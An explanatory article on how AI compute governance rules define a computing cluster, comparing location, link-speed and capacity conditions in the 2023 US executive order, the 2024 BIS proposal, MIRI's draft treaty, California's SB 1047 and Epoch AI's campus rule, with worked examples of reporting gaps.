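# Defining an AI computing cluster by location and network speed

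## Why do rules on AI computing count chips by site?

An AI computing cluster is a set of chips that train or run an AI model together. The most capable models, called frontier models, need more chips than most organisations can assemble, so a government that knows where the big clusters are knows roughly who can build one. Some rules therefore require owners to report clusters above a certain size, admit inspectors, or ask permission before training. Such rules must specify which chips belong to one cluster. They usually start with location, counting chips together only if they are in the same building or campus. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for example, counted machines in a single datacenter.

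### Chips, nodes and sites

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, much faster than an ordinary computer processor. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the leading maker. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP.

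Chips differ widely in speed, so many proposals convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, so a chip four times as fast counts as four H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which also affects a chip's performance in training, though Scher and colleagues consider memory less important than speed.

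A server is a single machine, and a common type holds eight H100s. Several servers fit in a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person, and in the newest designs the whole rack works almost as one machine. NVIDIA lists its current Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as having 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. It puts the rack's speed at 288,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and that equals about 291 H100s.

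A node is a self-contained group of chips with fast links inside it and slower links to other groups. It can be a server, a rack or a roomful of racks, depending on where the links become slower. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses "node" to mean one unit of hardware in a network spread over many places.

A datacenter is the building or campus that houses the computing hardware, along with its power supply and cooling. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt datacenter has room for 40,000 of the company's newest GPUs, equivalent to about 162,000 H100s.

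### Why training needs fast links

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and compute a small correction to each parameter that would reduce the error. The full set of corrections is called the gradient.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single H100 would need 32 years to complete 10^24 operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many operations. Developers therefore divide the training data among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Once every group has computed a gradient from its share of the data, the groups exchange their gradients and average them. Each group then applies the same averaged correction, so the copies are still identical when the next round begins. Without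 the exchange, the copies would drift apart and the developer would end up with many weakly trained models.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips within a group also divide the model itself. They must then exchange intermediate results within every round, which requires the fastest links. Google trained its Gemini models this way, according to its own report, quoted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Google split the model among chips inside each "superpod", a block of 4,096 chips, and split the data across superpods.

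Links get slower at each step away from the chip. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU inside the Vera Rubin rack and 0.45 terabytes per second to the network outside it. Both figures add the two directions together, so a GPU can send about 12,000 Gbit/s (billion bits per second) to other GPUs in the rack and 1,800 Gbit/s outside it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the network cards that join the racks at 1,600 Gbit/s per GPU. Older data halls are slower, and Rahman takes 400 Gbit/s or more as standard for a modern datacenter.

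Links between datacenters have no standard speed. An owner leases optical fibre and can add more strands, or more channels of light on each strand, so capacity depends largely on what the owner will pay. That capacity can be high enough for ordinary training. Google's superpods stood in several datacenters, and Google reported that its network let them average gradients in every round. Rahman also cites a 2025 design by Sevilla and Troynikov that joins 23 large datacenters with 4,800 km of fibre.

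Home broadband is the slowest. Rahman quotes average US speeds for April 2026 from the speed-testing company Ookla of 310 Mbit/s (million bits per second) for downloads and 57 Mbit/s for uploads. These averages are probably medians, since Ezee Fiber, a broadband provider, gives nearly the same numbers for February and calls them medians.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and its training gradient holds one correction for each. At two bytes per correction, the gradient takes up 810 gigabytes. The table shows how long it takes to send that much data once over a single link at these speeds.

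| Link | Speed in one direction | Time for 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a Vera Rubin rack, per GPU | 12,000 Gbit/s | 0.5 seconds |
| Between racks in a hall, per GPU | 1,800 Gbit/s | 3.6 seconds |
| Between datacenters | depends on the fibre leased | varies |
| US home broadband, upload | 0.057 Gbit/s | 32 hours |

In a real cluster, many chips share the transfer and each sends only a part, so the absolute times are shorter, but the argument depends on the ratios. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges over one home connection would spend 36 years uploading. Newer methods exchange results far less often and compress them heavily, which weakens the argument considerably, but for years it was a sound reason to expect a frontier model to be trained at one site.

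### Why the site became the unit

Developers had their own reasons to put their chips in one place. Rahman lists fast links between all the chips, repair staff who can reach every machine, and shared memory, which makes a run less vulnerable to hardware faults. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips and that relatively few large datacenters hold most of the world's AI computing power. Counting chips by site therefore matched how the industry was already building.

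An outsider can also find a site. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. A large collection of chips also draws a lot of power and must shed the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how visible a site is at different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it fits on roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such a small building with this cooling equipment stands out in a satellite image.

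Smaller sites are harder to detect. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise datacenters from above. It found every site over 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is a single study of a handful of buildings, and an intelligence agency may well do better. Still, Scher and colleagues reach similar estimates. They conclude that sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and those of 10,000 are probably traceable, while it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult.

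High power consumption does not reliably identify a site that holds AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide above 10 megawatts, most of which need not hold AI chips, and cryptocurrency mines and smelters draw the same kind of steady load. An inspector can settle the question by going inside, where racks and cooling equipment are unmistakable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose using satellite images to find suspect buildings and inspections to check them. They also propose adopting an existing practice of inspecting facilities during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. Once a site is under supervision, its operator can shut down every chip in it from a single point.

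These advantages apply to big sites, so they support a rule that starts at around 10,000 H100-equivalents much better than one that starts at 16, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Nobody can pick out a cluster of 16 from the air, so the authorities would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants.

### Per-site and aggregate thresholds

A per-site threshold applies to the chips at each location separately, while an aggregate threshold applies to the total that one owner or one state holds across all its locations. The two can give very different results for an owner with many sites.

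Suppose that a rule requires registration of any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A university with 17 H100s in one room has to register. A company with 1,000 sites of exactly 16 holds

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 H100-equivalents,

about 940 times as much as the university, and has nothing to register, because none of its sites is over the limit. Under an aggregate threshold of 16, the company would have had to report as soon as it put a chip in a second site.

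A company can still avoid reporting under a lower per-site limit by using more sites. With a limit of 8, it needs 2,000 sites for the same stock. The amount that can go unreported is the limit multiplied by the number of sites, and a rule based only on location does not cap the number of sites. Scher and colleagues saw this problem, and their draft also counts chips that an owner networks to work together, wherever they are.

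The same method works at larger sizes. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 datacenters with 5,000 H100s each, which together make up a cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, too little, in their view, to be detected from its power use. They report that earlier writers called this "structured training", after the financial practice of splitting a large transaction so that each part stays below a reporting limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes an owner doing the same with a training run, splitting it into tasks that each stay within the cluster limit while their total exceeds the threshold for the whole run.

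The gap matters most for an agreement that deliberately exempts some chips. Scher and colleagues exempt small sets for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit at that size would affect almost no private individuals, and smaller sets would be even harder to find. They also judged small sets fairly harmless, because their draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed would need two years to reach that total. That reasoning holds for a set working alone, but if 1,000 such sets could work together with no loss of efficiency, they would reach the same total in under 18 hours. Separate sites do lose efficiency, and the seriousness of the gap depends on how much they lose.

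An agreement can also miss chips it was meant to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten start with a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If each of those chips equalled one H100, they would fill 62,500 sites of 16 chips each.

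Even a register that listed 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips would miss about 20,000, more than the company in the example holds. Scher and colleagues argue for this reason that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and Barnett makes the same point about hardware that states fail to track. A per-site rule makes the number of unmonitored chips hard to know even when everyone obeys it, because owners of small sites do not have to report anything.

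Counting all of an owner's chips together is difficult in practice because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot tell from it what other chips the owner has. The regulator needs ownership records, and needs to know when two companies are really one. Even so, ownership records may be a better starting point than locating datacenters. Epoch AI matched 78% of the chips to an owner, while the datacenters it had located held only 15% of them. Its catalogue of datacenters covered only large sites, so a wider search would find more.

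## What did the 2023 US executive order count as a cluster?

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. Companies developing the most capable models had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order based both requirements on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

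The Secretary had to define the technical conditions for both duties and keep them up to date. In the meantime, default conditions applied. A model fell under the order if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster fell under section 4.2(b)(ii) if it had a set of machines that met all of these conditions:

- They were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
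- They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- Their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The order joins its conditions with "and", so a set of machines that fails to meet one of them does not have to be reported, however far it exceeds the others.

### A single datacenter

Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, but not "datacenter" or "cluster". An owner with two buildings on one campus therefore cannot tell from the text whether they are one datacenter or two. If each building holds 60,000 H100s, they exceed 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits only when counted together. A regulator could draw the boundary around a shared power supply, a fence or a street address, and might get a different answer each time.

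It is also unclear who had to report a cluster shared by several companies. Many datacenters rent space to more than one company. The location condition counted all their machines together, but the duty to report fell on whoever possessed a cluster, and a tenant with a third of the machines possessed only part of one. The order also had no provision for adding up the holdings of related companies.

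The conditions apply to a "set of machines" that the cluster has, which need not be the whole cluster. This matters when a cluster spans several sites. If a company trains one model on 110,000 H100s in Ohio and 50,000 in Iowa, the Ohio machines meet the conditions by themselves, so the company has a cluster to report. It is less clear whether the report must include the Iowa machines, because companies must report the total computing power of "each cluster", but the order doesn't define where a cluster ends. If the company then moves 20,000 chips from Ohio to Iowa, leaving 90,000 in Ohio and 70,000 in Iowa, it no longer has anything to report by a 16-bit count, because neither site meets the conditions by itself.

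### Links of over 100 Gbit/s

Machines in a datacenter usually connect through a series of switches rather than by direct cables. The word "transitively" covers this arrangement. If machine A has a fast enough link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even with no cable between them. An inspector could apply the test by drawing every machine as a point and every link of over 100 Gbit/s as a line. Points joined by lines, directly or through other points, form one set, and all the chips in that set count together.

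The test depends only on the speed of the links, not on how many machines share them. Two halls in the same building, each with 60,000 H100s, would count as one set if a single 400 Gbit/s cable joined them, although the cable would give each chip in a hall only 6.7 Mbit/s, about an eighth of the upload speed of a typical US home. If 1,000 cables of 100 Gbit/s each replaced that cable, the halls could exchange data 250 times as fast. But they would become two sets if the limit applies to each link separately, because no single cable is over 100 Gbit/s. The single cable would carry the 810-gigabyte gradient of Llama 3.1 in 16 seconds, and the 1,000 cables would carry it in less than a tenth of a second.

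It is unclear whether the limit applies to each link, each machine or each chip. A server with eight H100s can have one network card for all of them or one card per chip, so which servers pass depends on how the limit is read.

| Network cards in an eight-chip server | Per link | Per machine | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card of 400 Gbit/s | 400: passes | 400: passes | 50: fails |
| Eight cards of 100 Gbit/s | 100: fails | 800: passes | 100: fails |
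| Eight cards of 400 Gbit/s | 400: passes | 3,200: passes | 400: passes |

The order also doesn't say whether to count a link's speed in one direction or both. NVIDIA adds the two directions together, which would make a 100 Gbit/s link count as 200 Gbit/s and meet the order's threshold.

The reading makes no difference for new equipment such as the Vera Rubin racks, whose network cards are far over the limit. It matters for older halls, and for an owner who would rather not report and can connect halls with slower equipment.

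### 10^20 operations per second

An owner can calculate a cluster's "theoretical maximum" capacity without measuring anything, by multiplying the rated speed of each chip by the number of chips. But a chip has several rated speeds. The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, regardless of how many bits they have, and chips handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Its rated speed doubles again with sparsity, a hardware feature that skips zeros, provided that the model has enough zeros in the right places.

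Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A chip does both in one step, which can count as one operation or two.

| Method of counting | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-add as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-add as two | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, multiply-add as two | 1,979 | 50,500 |
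| 8-bit, multiply-add as two, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The highest and lowest counts differ by a factor of eight. The chips for a reportable cluster would cost between $800 million and $6.3 billion at about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. Chip makers normally count a multiply-add as two operations, so the first row is the least plausible. Of the other three, a cautious owner would use the lowest count, while an owner who preferred not to report would use the 16-bit count.

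Newer chips bring the number down. NVIDIA's figure for the Vera Rubin rack works out at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each GPU, so the limit is

10^20 ÷ (4 × 10^15) = 25,000 GPUs,

or 348 racks. By NVIDIA's estimate of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt datacenter, that many would need about 63 megawatts, whereas 101,000 H100s would need roughly 100. Counting shorter number formats would lower the figure further. A fixed limit in operations per second therefore takes in smaller sites with each generation of chips, and an owner who refits a hall can cross it without adding a single GPU.

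A cluster exactly at the limit, running at full speed, would reach the order's threshold for models in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days.

Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, and 40% of rated speed is fairly typical. At that rate, a cluster at the limit takes 29 days to finish the run. The limit is rather generous, because an owner with half that capacity could finish the same run in 58 days, and one with a tenth in 289 days, without having a cluster to report.

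A US developer that divided its hardware among several sites still had to report the model, because the condition for models applied to the total number of operations, wherever the training took place. But the government lost a way to check that developers were reporting. A list of clusters would have shown who was able to train such a model, including anyone who did so without reporting it.

### Foreign training runs on US clouds

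That safeguard did not exist for foreign customers of US cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Because of concern about cyberattacks, Section 4.2(c) of the order directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model with potentially dangerous cyber capabilities. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to give the provider the same information.

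Section 4.2(c)(iii) also set a default definition, under which a model qualified if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the same conditions of location, link speed and capacity. US developers had to report either a large run or a large cluster, whereas a foreign customer's run counted only if it was large and took place on a large cluster at a single site.

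A foreign company could rent 20,000 H100s in each of two US datacenters, and each site would be below 10^20 operations per second even at 8 bits with sparsity. Training at 16 bits and 40% of rated speed, the two sites together would complete 10^26 operations in 73 days, and under the default definition the provider would have nothing to report. One site alone would finish the same run in 146 days, and the provider would not have to report that run either.

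The Secretary could have replaced this test at any time. The Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud providers in January 2024. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that the department still had to determine what a "large" AI model was, and recommended a threshold based on computing power that the department would adjust over time. A threshold on a run's total operations, with no condition about the cluster, would have covered both of these cases.

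### The proposal of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export controls for the Commerce Department, was responsible for collecting the domestic reports. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register (2024). These would require companies and individuals to email BIS every quarter if they were engaged in a training run of over 10^26 operations or were acquiring or building a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer.

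The proposal changed the definition of a cluster. The machines now needed links of more than 300 Gbit/s, up from 100, but no longer had to be in a single datacenter. Their capacity still had to exceed 10^20 operations per second, now measured "without sparsity", and a note specified that a multiply-add counted as two operations.

Without that condition, two distant sites with a fast enough link between them would count as one cluster. The higher speed threshold narrowed the definition by excluding clusters with links between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. The table applies both definitions to several arrangements of H100s, with performance counted at 16-bit precision. It assumes that the speed threshold applies to each link and that a cable between two sites can count as datacenter networking.

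| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 in one datacenter, 400 Gbit/s links | Report | Report |
| 120,000 in one datacenter, 200 Gbit/s links | Report | No report |
| 60,000 in each of two datacenters, 400 Gbit/s links within and between them | No report | Report |
| 60,000 in each of two datacenters, 400 Gbit/s links within and 200 Gbit/s between them | No report | No report |
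| 90,000 in one datacenter, 400 Gbit/s links | No report | No report |

The third row shows sites joined by a fast link, which the order did not cover and the proposal would have covered. In the fourth row, the owner avoids having to report by using a slower connection between the sites. The proposal's value would therefore have depended on how well chips can train together over a slow link.

Even the third row is less certain than it looks. The explanatory part of the Federal Register notice refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the proposed regulation itself kept the phrase "data center networking". A company could argue that a fibre cable between two cities is not datacenter networking. If BIS accepted that argument, the rule would still have a location condition in practice, although its text doesn't state one.

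The proposal excluded sparsity, which removes the lowest count in the H100 table, and its note on multiply-adds removes the highest. But it did not fix the length of the numbers, so an owner could still choose between counts of 101,000 chips at 16 bits and 50,500 at 8 bits.

BIS gave no reason for the new definition. Its notice first described the proposal as including the order's technical conditions, then asked for comments on "proposed updated collection parameters", meaning the new conditions. The increase to 300 Gbit/s may only reflect faster equipment, since 400 Gbit/s was becoming standard in new datacenters. BIS may have dropped the location requirement because it thought a fast link mattered more than being at one site. Google had already reported training its Gemini models across several datacenters. California's SB 1047, a bill from the same year that also defined a cluster without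 requiring a single site, could also have influenced BIS.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The range is wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry more than seven months earlier. It also combines models and clusters, so it doesn't show how many companies had a reportable cluster, or how many more would have had one without the location condition. BIS expected the number to rise as the technology advanced, unless it also raised the thresholds.

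Ownership remained a weak point. The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. In *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the law firm Steptoe noted that the text did not mention subsidiaries and took this to suggest that they fell outside the rule. On that reading, a US company could place a cluster abroad in the name of a foreign subsidiary without having to report it. A subsidiary formed under US law would presumably still count, because it is itself a US organisation.

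### Comments on the definition

BIS asked specifically for views on the thresholds and took comments until 11 October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, objected to the size of the cluster limit. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) notes in a footnote that a cluster at the limit could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 11 days and train a reportable biological model in 1,000 seconds. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better limit, because that is roughly the speed needed to finish the 10^26-operation run within one quarter.

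That is a loose fit, as Chaudhry acknowledged by giving the figure only to the nearest order of magnitude. At 10^19 operations per second, the run takes 116 days at full speed and 289 days at 40%. Still, the lower limit would have covered sites starting at about 10,100 H100s instead of 101,000. The main text of the comment adopted the order's definition for a proposed national registry of chips, including the single-datacenter requirement that BIS had just removed.

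MIRI (2024), the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, did not object to the definition but asked for information that would help BIS detect what the definition missed. It wanted owners to describe the links between the chips in each cluster. It also wanted cloud providers to identify customers who used less computing power than the reporting threshold, since this "may indicate attempts to circumvent reporting requirements". With these records, BIS might have noticed a customer who rented slightly less than the threshold in several places.

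MIRI also recommended that BIS add a fifth topic to its questions, covering the location, capabilities, use and security of each cluster. The four topics in the proposal all concerned models: how companies train them, who holds them, how they perform in safety tests, and other risks. The executive order had required owners to report the location and computing power of their clusters. BIS could still have asked for this information, because the list of topics was not exhaustive, but the proposed regulation did not itself require it.

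Industry groups were more worried about paperwork. BIS had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each, which its members considered too low. The Chamber asked BIS to make the reports annual and to clarify whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. Two technology trade associations, CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), raised much the same points.

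Both associations also asked for a consistent way of measuring computing power, and recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those principles deal with the number of operations used to train a model, so they would probably not have settled which of a chip's rated speeds to use when adding up a cluster's capacity.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, rejected thresholds based on computing power. It argued that a model trained with less computing power could perform better and pose a greater risk than a larger one, so BIS should measure performance instead. This is a reasonable objection to the threshold for models, but it is harder to apply to clusters. A cluster has no performance to test until somebody has trained a model on it, and the purpose of reporting clusters was to know about them before then. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group,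 instead supported computing power as an interim threshold that would change over time (*Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, 2024).

Other groups focused on the reporting process. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and suggested better protection for the reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and outsiders. This could also have helped with clusters, since an employee might know about machines the employer had left out of its reports.

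The comments by MIRI, METR, Chaudhry, the three industry groups and the Center for Data Innovation do not discuss why BIS dropped the location condition or raised the speed limit. So they offer no evidence that companies found the old condition unworkable, or that anyone had used it to avoid reporting.

### The revocation of January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. This ended both the default definition of a cluster and the instruction to the Commerce Department to write a better one. *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block on a later export regulation, calls the order "now-repealed".

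The BIS proposal had not become law by then. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on text from November 2024. No final rule appears to have followed, so the definition without a location condition never took effect, and BIS never had to decide whether a cable between two cities was datacenter networking.

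The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, the law under which BIS had intended to collect the reports. But the act does not define an AI cluster or impose a standing duty to report one. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly. Without such a law, the requirements depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel.

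## How do other definitions of a cluster differ?

The executive order joined its conditions on location, link speed and capacity with "and", so an owner who missed one of them had nothing to report. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 uses similar conditions but joins most of them with "or". A set of AI chips is a "covered chip cluster" if its capacity is above 16 H100-equivalents and it meets at least one of these tests:

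- Location: the chips are "physically co-located".
- Speed: the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Joint work: the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

Under the order, owners must report a cluster only if it meets every condition, whereas the draft treaty covers chips that meet any one of its tests. To stay outside the draft, an owner has to hold no more than 16 H100-equivalents at any site, keep the links between sites slow, and never run one job across them.

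### What "or" changes

Under the location test, chips don't need to be networked to count as a cluster. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster, without mentioning cables between them. A warehouse of boxed chips would presumably count too, but the order would not have covered it because the chips aren't connected. The wider rule makes sense for a treaty against secret training, since the owner could unpack the chips later.

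The draft also has no condition on ownership. If two companies each keep ten H100s in the same rented hall, the chips together count as a covered cluster. Under the order, this kind of sharing made it unclear who had to report. The draft mostly avoids that problem by placing the duty on governments. Each state has 120 days to find the clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and register them.

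The speed test gives inspectors something they can measure. Suppose an owner has ten H100s in each of two buildings across a city, connected by a 100 Gbit/s cable. An inspector can treat the 20 chips as one cluster because of the cable's speed, without having to prove what the owner sent through it.

The joint-work test has no minimum speed and no maximum distance, so it applies even to training over home broadband. But it depends on what the chips are doing, so an inspector who finds one room with 16 H100s has found nothing unlawful unless evidence links it to other rooms. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that, although the draft already prohibited such training, an owner with thousands of GPUs in small nodes could deny that they were linked if inspectors discovered one. MIRI has since added a limit on memory to make this harder.

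"Workloads" also covers more than training. The draft doesn't define how closely machines must cooperate to count as working "together", so a company that answers customers' queries from 20 offices, each with one H100, might have a covered cluster.

Article V of the draft adds rules against splitting clusters. Small sets of chips may stay outside declared facilities only if their owners do not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. States also promise not to break up or reassign chips so that a covered cluster no longer counts as one. This promise clearly applies to an owner who divides an existing datacenter, but it is less clear whether it applies to someone who buys chips in lots of 16 from the start and never has a larger set to divide.

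The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit. This wording needs fixing because, read literally, it includes any 17 H100s in the world, even if 17 strangers own them. Article V would then make little sense, because it lets small sets remain unmonitored. Scher and colleagues evidently meant the three tests to apply to every set.

### Why 16 chips and 25 Gbit/s

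The draft's size limit is about 6,300 times lower than the order's 10^20 operations per second. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which would take 16 H100s two years, and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 unregistered H100s could reach the monitored range in 7.3 days.

Scher and colleagues would have set a lower limit if they had thought it enforceable, and they expect that it may have to fall to 8. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI admits that even 16 is probably too small to monitor reliably, and hopes that a run of 730 days would attract attention. Scher and colleagues also describe a more gradual start, in which states would register sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. They worry that the delay would give states time to hide chips.

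Like the order's limit, this one covers smaller sets of chips as chips improve, and four of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin GPUs already exceed it. The argument that almost no private individual owns this much hardware weakens as the same computing speed gets cheaper.

The draft does deal with a problem in the order, under which an H100 had several rated speeds. It scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. It excludes sparsity and counts a multiply-add as two operations. For an H100, this gives

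990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits.

The choice of number format therefore makes almost no difference.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s to separate datacenters from everyone else. It is a sixteenth of the 400 Gbit/s that is standard in a modern datacenter, but about 80 times the average US home download speed and 440 times the upload speed, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. MIRI explains that developers considered links below the limit impractically slow for training. Whether such links are too slow depends on training methods, which have changed a good deal.

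### How to add up 25 Gbit/s

The draft defines the bandwidth of a cluster as "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", meaning separate machines, but not which connections belong in the sum. If every machine's internet connection counts, slow machines can reach the limit by numbers alone:

250 × 100 Mbit/s = 25,000 Mbit/s = 25 Gbit/s.

One more machine takes the total over the limit. At the average US download speed of 310 Mbit/s, 81 machines would be enough.

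Even fewer machines are needed if each pair counts as a separate link. For example, 23 machines form 253 pairs, which total 25.3 Gbit/s at 100 Mbit/s per pair, although no machine could use all its links at full speed at once. Under either interpretation, a few hundred strangers with AI chips at home could form a covered cluster even if they had never exchanged data.

The definition was probably meant more narrowly. The notes compare 25 Gbit/s with the speed of internet connections outside datacenters, which only makes sense for one machine or one pair of machines at a time. The sum would then cover parallel cables between the same two machines, so an owner could not avoid the definition by replacing one fast cable with many slow ones. An owner could do that under the order if its speed threshold applied to each link separately.

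Even the broad reading would miss some networks of small nodes. Rahman models a run of 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which the draft's ban applies, on 34 nodes with 100 Mbit/s each. With one connection counted per node, their bandwidth totals 3.4 Gbit/s, which is too low for the broad reading to cover. The joint-work test covers that run at any network speed, so the ambiguity matters mainly for people whose machines are not working together. Replacing the sum with "between any two machines" would protect them, but MIRI did not change the wording when it amended the definition in 2026.

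### Speed without location in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill's definition of a computing cluster kept the executive order's conditions on link speed and capacity but dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. An earlier version of the bill had the same wording, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows. The legislature had therefore passed a definition without a location condition before the Commerce Department proposed its own in September 2024. The speed limits differed, so a 200 Gbit/s link between two sites would have made them one cluster under SB 1047 but not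 under the federal proposal.

SB 1047 used the definition to decide which companies would have had to check their customers. Anyone operating a computing cluster would have needed written procedures for customers renting enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train such a model.

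This would have helped with customers who spread their training over several sites. If a customer rented 20,000 H100s in each of two datacenters, and the provider had a large enough cluster somewhere in its network, the provider would have had to look at the customer's combined resources, even though neither set of chips was a cluster by itself. A provider with only small sites connected by slow links would have had no such duty.

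Like the federal proposal, the bill did not define "data center networking", so it left the status of a cable between two cities open.

### Campuses and neighbouring buildings

In its list of GPU clusters, the research group Epoch AI counts chips as one cluster if they are on a "continuous campus without significant physical separation". Two halls on one campus therefore count together. The rule has no minimum network speed, because Epoch AI regards fast links as something that only some clusters have.

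To be included in that list, a cluster built from 2017 to 2024 had to have at least 1% of the capacity of the largest cluster known at the time it began operating. For later clusters, the minimum is fixed at 1,000 H100s, which was 1% of the capacity of the leading cluster at the end of 2024.

A regulator could also adopt a moving limit, so that the rule wouldn't cover more and more ordinary sites as chips improve. Epoch AI now puts the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, so a limit set at 1% of the largest site would be about 11,000. But a company could then fall off the register because a competitor had built a bigger site, even if the company's own chips were as dangerous as before.

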